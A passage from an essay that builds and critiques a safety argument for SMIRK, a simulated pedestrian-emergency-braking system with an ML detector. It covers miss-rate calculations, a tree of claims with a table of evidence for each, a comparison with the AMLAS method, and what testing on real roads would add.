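| Braking logic | Passes on the image in time and applies the brakes | Brakes only if the detector and the check agree | Leaves the braking to the driver |

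The table gives the input check a duty that SMIRK's requirements never state, which is to let real people through. This duty needs a limit because it contributes directly to the number of missed pedestrians. If d is the share of people the detector misses and r is the share of detected people the check wrongly rejects, the total share missed is

m = d + (1 − d)r

The published counts for people within 50 metres give d = 0.19% and r = 3.2%, so m is 3.4%. The input check causes 94% of the misses. It also exceeds the exercise's invented limit of 1% on wrong rejections.

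### Challenging the first pass

Following Hawkins's advice, the exercise now pauses to look for ways in which the argument could be wrong. Four challenges lead to new claims.

**The radar may report a person late or not at all.** The scenario for a missed pedestrian begins with the radar's report, so it leaves out a failure to detect, as the garage-door scenario does. One of the two collisions suggests that this omission could matter. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second towards a person 20 metres away who was running at about 3 metres per second, which left roughly one second. Full braking for a second should slow a car by about 7 metres per second, but the car hit the person at 15.99 metres per second. The developers measured zero delay between the radar's report and the start of braking. A late report would explain both the impact speed and the zero delay, but a slow response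 from the brakes might too, and the published results do not show which it was.

The input check runs only after the detector has found someone, so if fog or another unfamiliar condition hides a pedestrian, the check never runs and the driver gets no warning. Borg and colleagues first tried giving the check the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But this version could not tell shapes from people because the background obscured the difference, so they switched to the area around the detected person. The exercise uses both versions. The whole-image check runs all the time and warns the driver of unfamiliar conditions.

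**The driver may not brake.** SMIRK relies on the driver whenever it misses or rejects a pedestrian, but none of its tests included a driver. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, when a human is the fallback.

**There may be other hazards.** The workshop found only two kinds, and the argument needs a claim that no others are serious.

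### The second pass: dividing the detector

On the second pass, the architect tries to divide the detector. One part of the network extracts features from the image, another combines features of different sizes, and the last outputs a position and a probability for each possible person.

But the architect cannot give these parts requirements of their own, because nobody can state which features the network should extract from a picture of a construction worker 30 metres away. Training adjusts about 7.5 million internal numbers together to improve the final output, so a tester can judge only that output. The loop therefore stops producing parts that can be checked separately after dividing the system once.

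The architect can still divide the *inputs*. The final test images contain only three human characters, none of whom appeared in the training images. The table uses the published counts for all distances:

| Group | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the input check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Male construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
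| Anyone at the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. The construction worker is a more serious problem. The detector finds him almost every time, but the input check then rejects him, perhaps because he looks less like the people in the training images.

All of these extra misses were within 50 metres. The worker and the woman appear in almost equal numbers of images, so he probably accounts for about 29,000 of the images at that range. SMIRK missed him in about 2,600 of them, or 9%, above the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they regarded as the hardest group, and SMIRK passed.

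The simulated encounters could easily have missed this problem. Only eight of them involved the worker, including repeats with random changes. If SMIRK failed to respond to him 9% of the time, it would still have almost an even chance of passing all eight.

Dividing the inputs into groups produces useful claims, but they all concern the same network. A developer who retrained it to find people at the edge of the image would therefore have to test every other group again.

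### The resulting claims

The two passes and the challenges produce this argument:

- SMIRK is acceptably safe in the simulator under its stated operating conditions.
  - It brakes for people in its path.
    - (1) The radar reports every person at least four seconds before a collision.
    - The detector finds people.
      - (2) It misses at most 7% of people within 50 metres.
      - (3) It meets the same limit for each human character in the simulator.
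      - (4) It meets the same limit for people at the edge of the image.
    - (5) The input check wrongly rejects at most 1% of detected people within 50 metres.
    - (6) At most 1% of five-image sequences contain more than one miss.
    - (7) The braking logic applies full braking within 0.1 second of the radar's report if the detector and the input check agree.
    - (8) Full braking that starts four seconds before a collision stops the car in time.
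  - It does not brake for no reason.
    - (9) The detector and the input check together produce false detections in at most 0.1% of images.
    - (10) The braking logic never brakes unless both agree.
  - Unfamiliar input does not make it dangerous.
    - (11) The input check rejects at least 99% of detections in images unlike the training data.
    - (12) SMIRK warns the driver when darkness or fog takes it outside its operating conditions.
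    - (13) The driver brakes in time when SMIRK does not.
  - (14) No other hazard, and no combination of hazards, creates an unacceptable risk.

The next table gives the evidence for each lowest-level claim. The limits in claims 5 and 11 were invented for this exercise. Claims 3 and 4 apply the 7% limit to separate groups, which the developers' requirements do not explicitly do.

| Claim | Test or proof | Published result | Is it verifiable? |
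|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Radar reports | Compare the reports with the simulator's record of positions | None | Yes |
| 2. Detector's misses | Test on new images | 0.18% | Yes |
| 3. Each character | The same test for all eight characters | Below 0.3% for the three in the final tests | Yes |
| 4. Edge of the image | The same test for these images | 16%, so the claim is false | Yes |
| 5. Wrong rejections | Count detected people whom the check rejects | 3.2%, so the claim is false | Yes |
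| 6. Repeated misses | Test on sequences | 2.3%, so the claim is false | Yes |
| 7. Prompt braking | Prove the logic correct and time the networks | The slowest image took 52 milliseconds | Yes |
| 8. Stopping in time | Calculate the stopping distance and test the brakes | No collision in 23 of 25 encounters; the other two began too close | Yes |
| 9. False detections | Test on images with and without people | 0.015% | Yes |
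| 10. No braking without agreement | Prove the logic correct | No proof, but no ghost braking in 26 tests | Yes |
| 11. Unfamiliar images | Test with objects absent from the training data | The check rejected every shape in the final tests | Only through a proxy |
| 12. Warning the driver | Simulate nightfall and fog | None, because the warning is an addition | Yes |
| 13. Driver's response | Trials with volunteers in a driving simulator | None | Only through a proxy |
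| 14. No other hazards | Independent hazard analysis | The workshop found two kinds of hazard | No |

Claim 8 is easy to support by calculation. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, while full braking on dry asphalt stops it in roughly 27 metres.

The result for claim 9 is better than it looks. The developers count a detection as false if the network's box around a person overlaps too little with the correct one. Most of the remaining false detections were of real children far away, and braking for them would have been right.

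Claim 11 depends on a proxy because simple shapes have to represent everything the model has never seen. For claim 14, a reviewer could find a missing hazard, but nobody can define the full set of hazards to search.

### How the result compares with the developers' argument

The exercise adds several things missing from the developers' argument. It limits how many real people the input check may reject, which leads to the discovery about the construction worker, and it includes the radar and the driver. It also shows that the permanent rejections and the ranking of ghost braking above missed pedestrians are both poorly suited to an empty road.

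The loop was only partly responsible for these findings. The radar and the driver were outside the scope of the developers' safety case, which covers only the learned component. Any careful reviewer could have found the changed limit on sequences by comparing the developers' written requirement with their results table. The exercise could find these problems only because Borg and colleagues published so much, including results unfavorable to SMIRK. The loop mostly contributed the table of responsibilities, which made it necessary to ask what the input check must *not* do.

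The exercise also missed a lot. The loop doesn't prompt the architect to check whether the training images cover every distance from 10 to 100 metres, whether the labels are correct, or whether the testers were independent of the developers. AMLAS includes all of these checks. Most of them give reasons to trust the test results, and without them the numbers in the table would be much weaker evidence. For example, claim 2 would have almost no support if the developers had tested the detector on its own training images.

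AMLAS also continues where the loop stops. The architect could not divide the network into parts with their own requirements, but the developers could still make claims about the data and training that produced it. Those claims can be checked, but no formula connects them to a miss rate. For example, including the complete set of distances in the training images makes a good detector more likely, but it doesn't show how good the detector is.

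### What a real road would add

On a real road, several claims would become harder to support, and some would need new limits.

**Ghost braking would become dangerous** with cars behind, so the workshop's ranking would make sense again. The limit would also have to change, because a rate per image does not show how often a car would brake. Suppose the radar wrongly predicts a collision with 20 objects an hour, such as signs on bends, and SMIRK brakes for 1 in 1,000 of them. The car would then brake wrongly once every 50 hours of driving, or about seven times a year for someone who drives an hour a day.

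In the simulator, pedestrians never change speed or direction, so a predicted collision always happens unless the car brakes. Real pedestrians may stop at the kerb, so a system that braked at full power four seconds before a predicted collision would often brake for someone who was about to stop.

**The images would vary far more.** Almost nothing in the simulated background changes except the clouds, and the only objects are people and simple shapes. Borg and colleagues regard it as an open question how to specify which non-human objects a simulated data set should contain. Real roads have animals, statues, posters of people, people in wheelchairs and people lying on the ground, but SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians. Claim 3 would then be verifiable only through a proxy, because nobody can test every kind of person.

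**Labels would be less reliable for images from real roads.** The simulator provides each pedestrian's exact position, but people would have to label real images, and their mistakes would affect both the training and the tests.

**The simulator's results might not hold on the road.** The developers gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Some of them had earlier run very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results. A safety case for the road would therefore need a claim that the simulator is realistic enough, supported by tests on a closed track.

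**The rest of the car would need a safety case.** RISE assumes that SMIRK's developers meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems. SMIRK's safety case also does not cover deliberate attacks.

The model would change under the team's 2021 plan, which includes a version for more varied roads and weather, trained partly on real images, and a later one with regular updates over the internet. In the last planned version, each car would retrain its own detector every night, so claims 2 to 6 and claim 9 would need new evidence for each car every morning.
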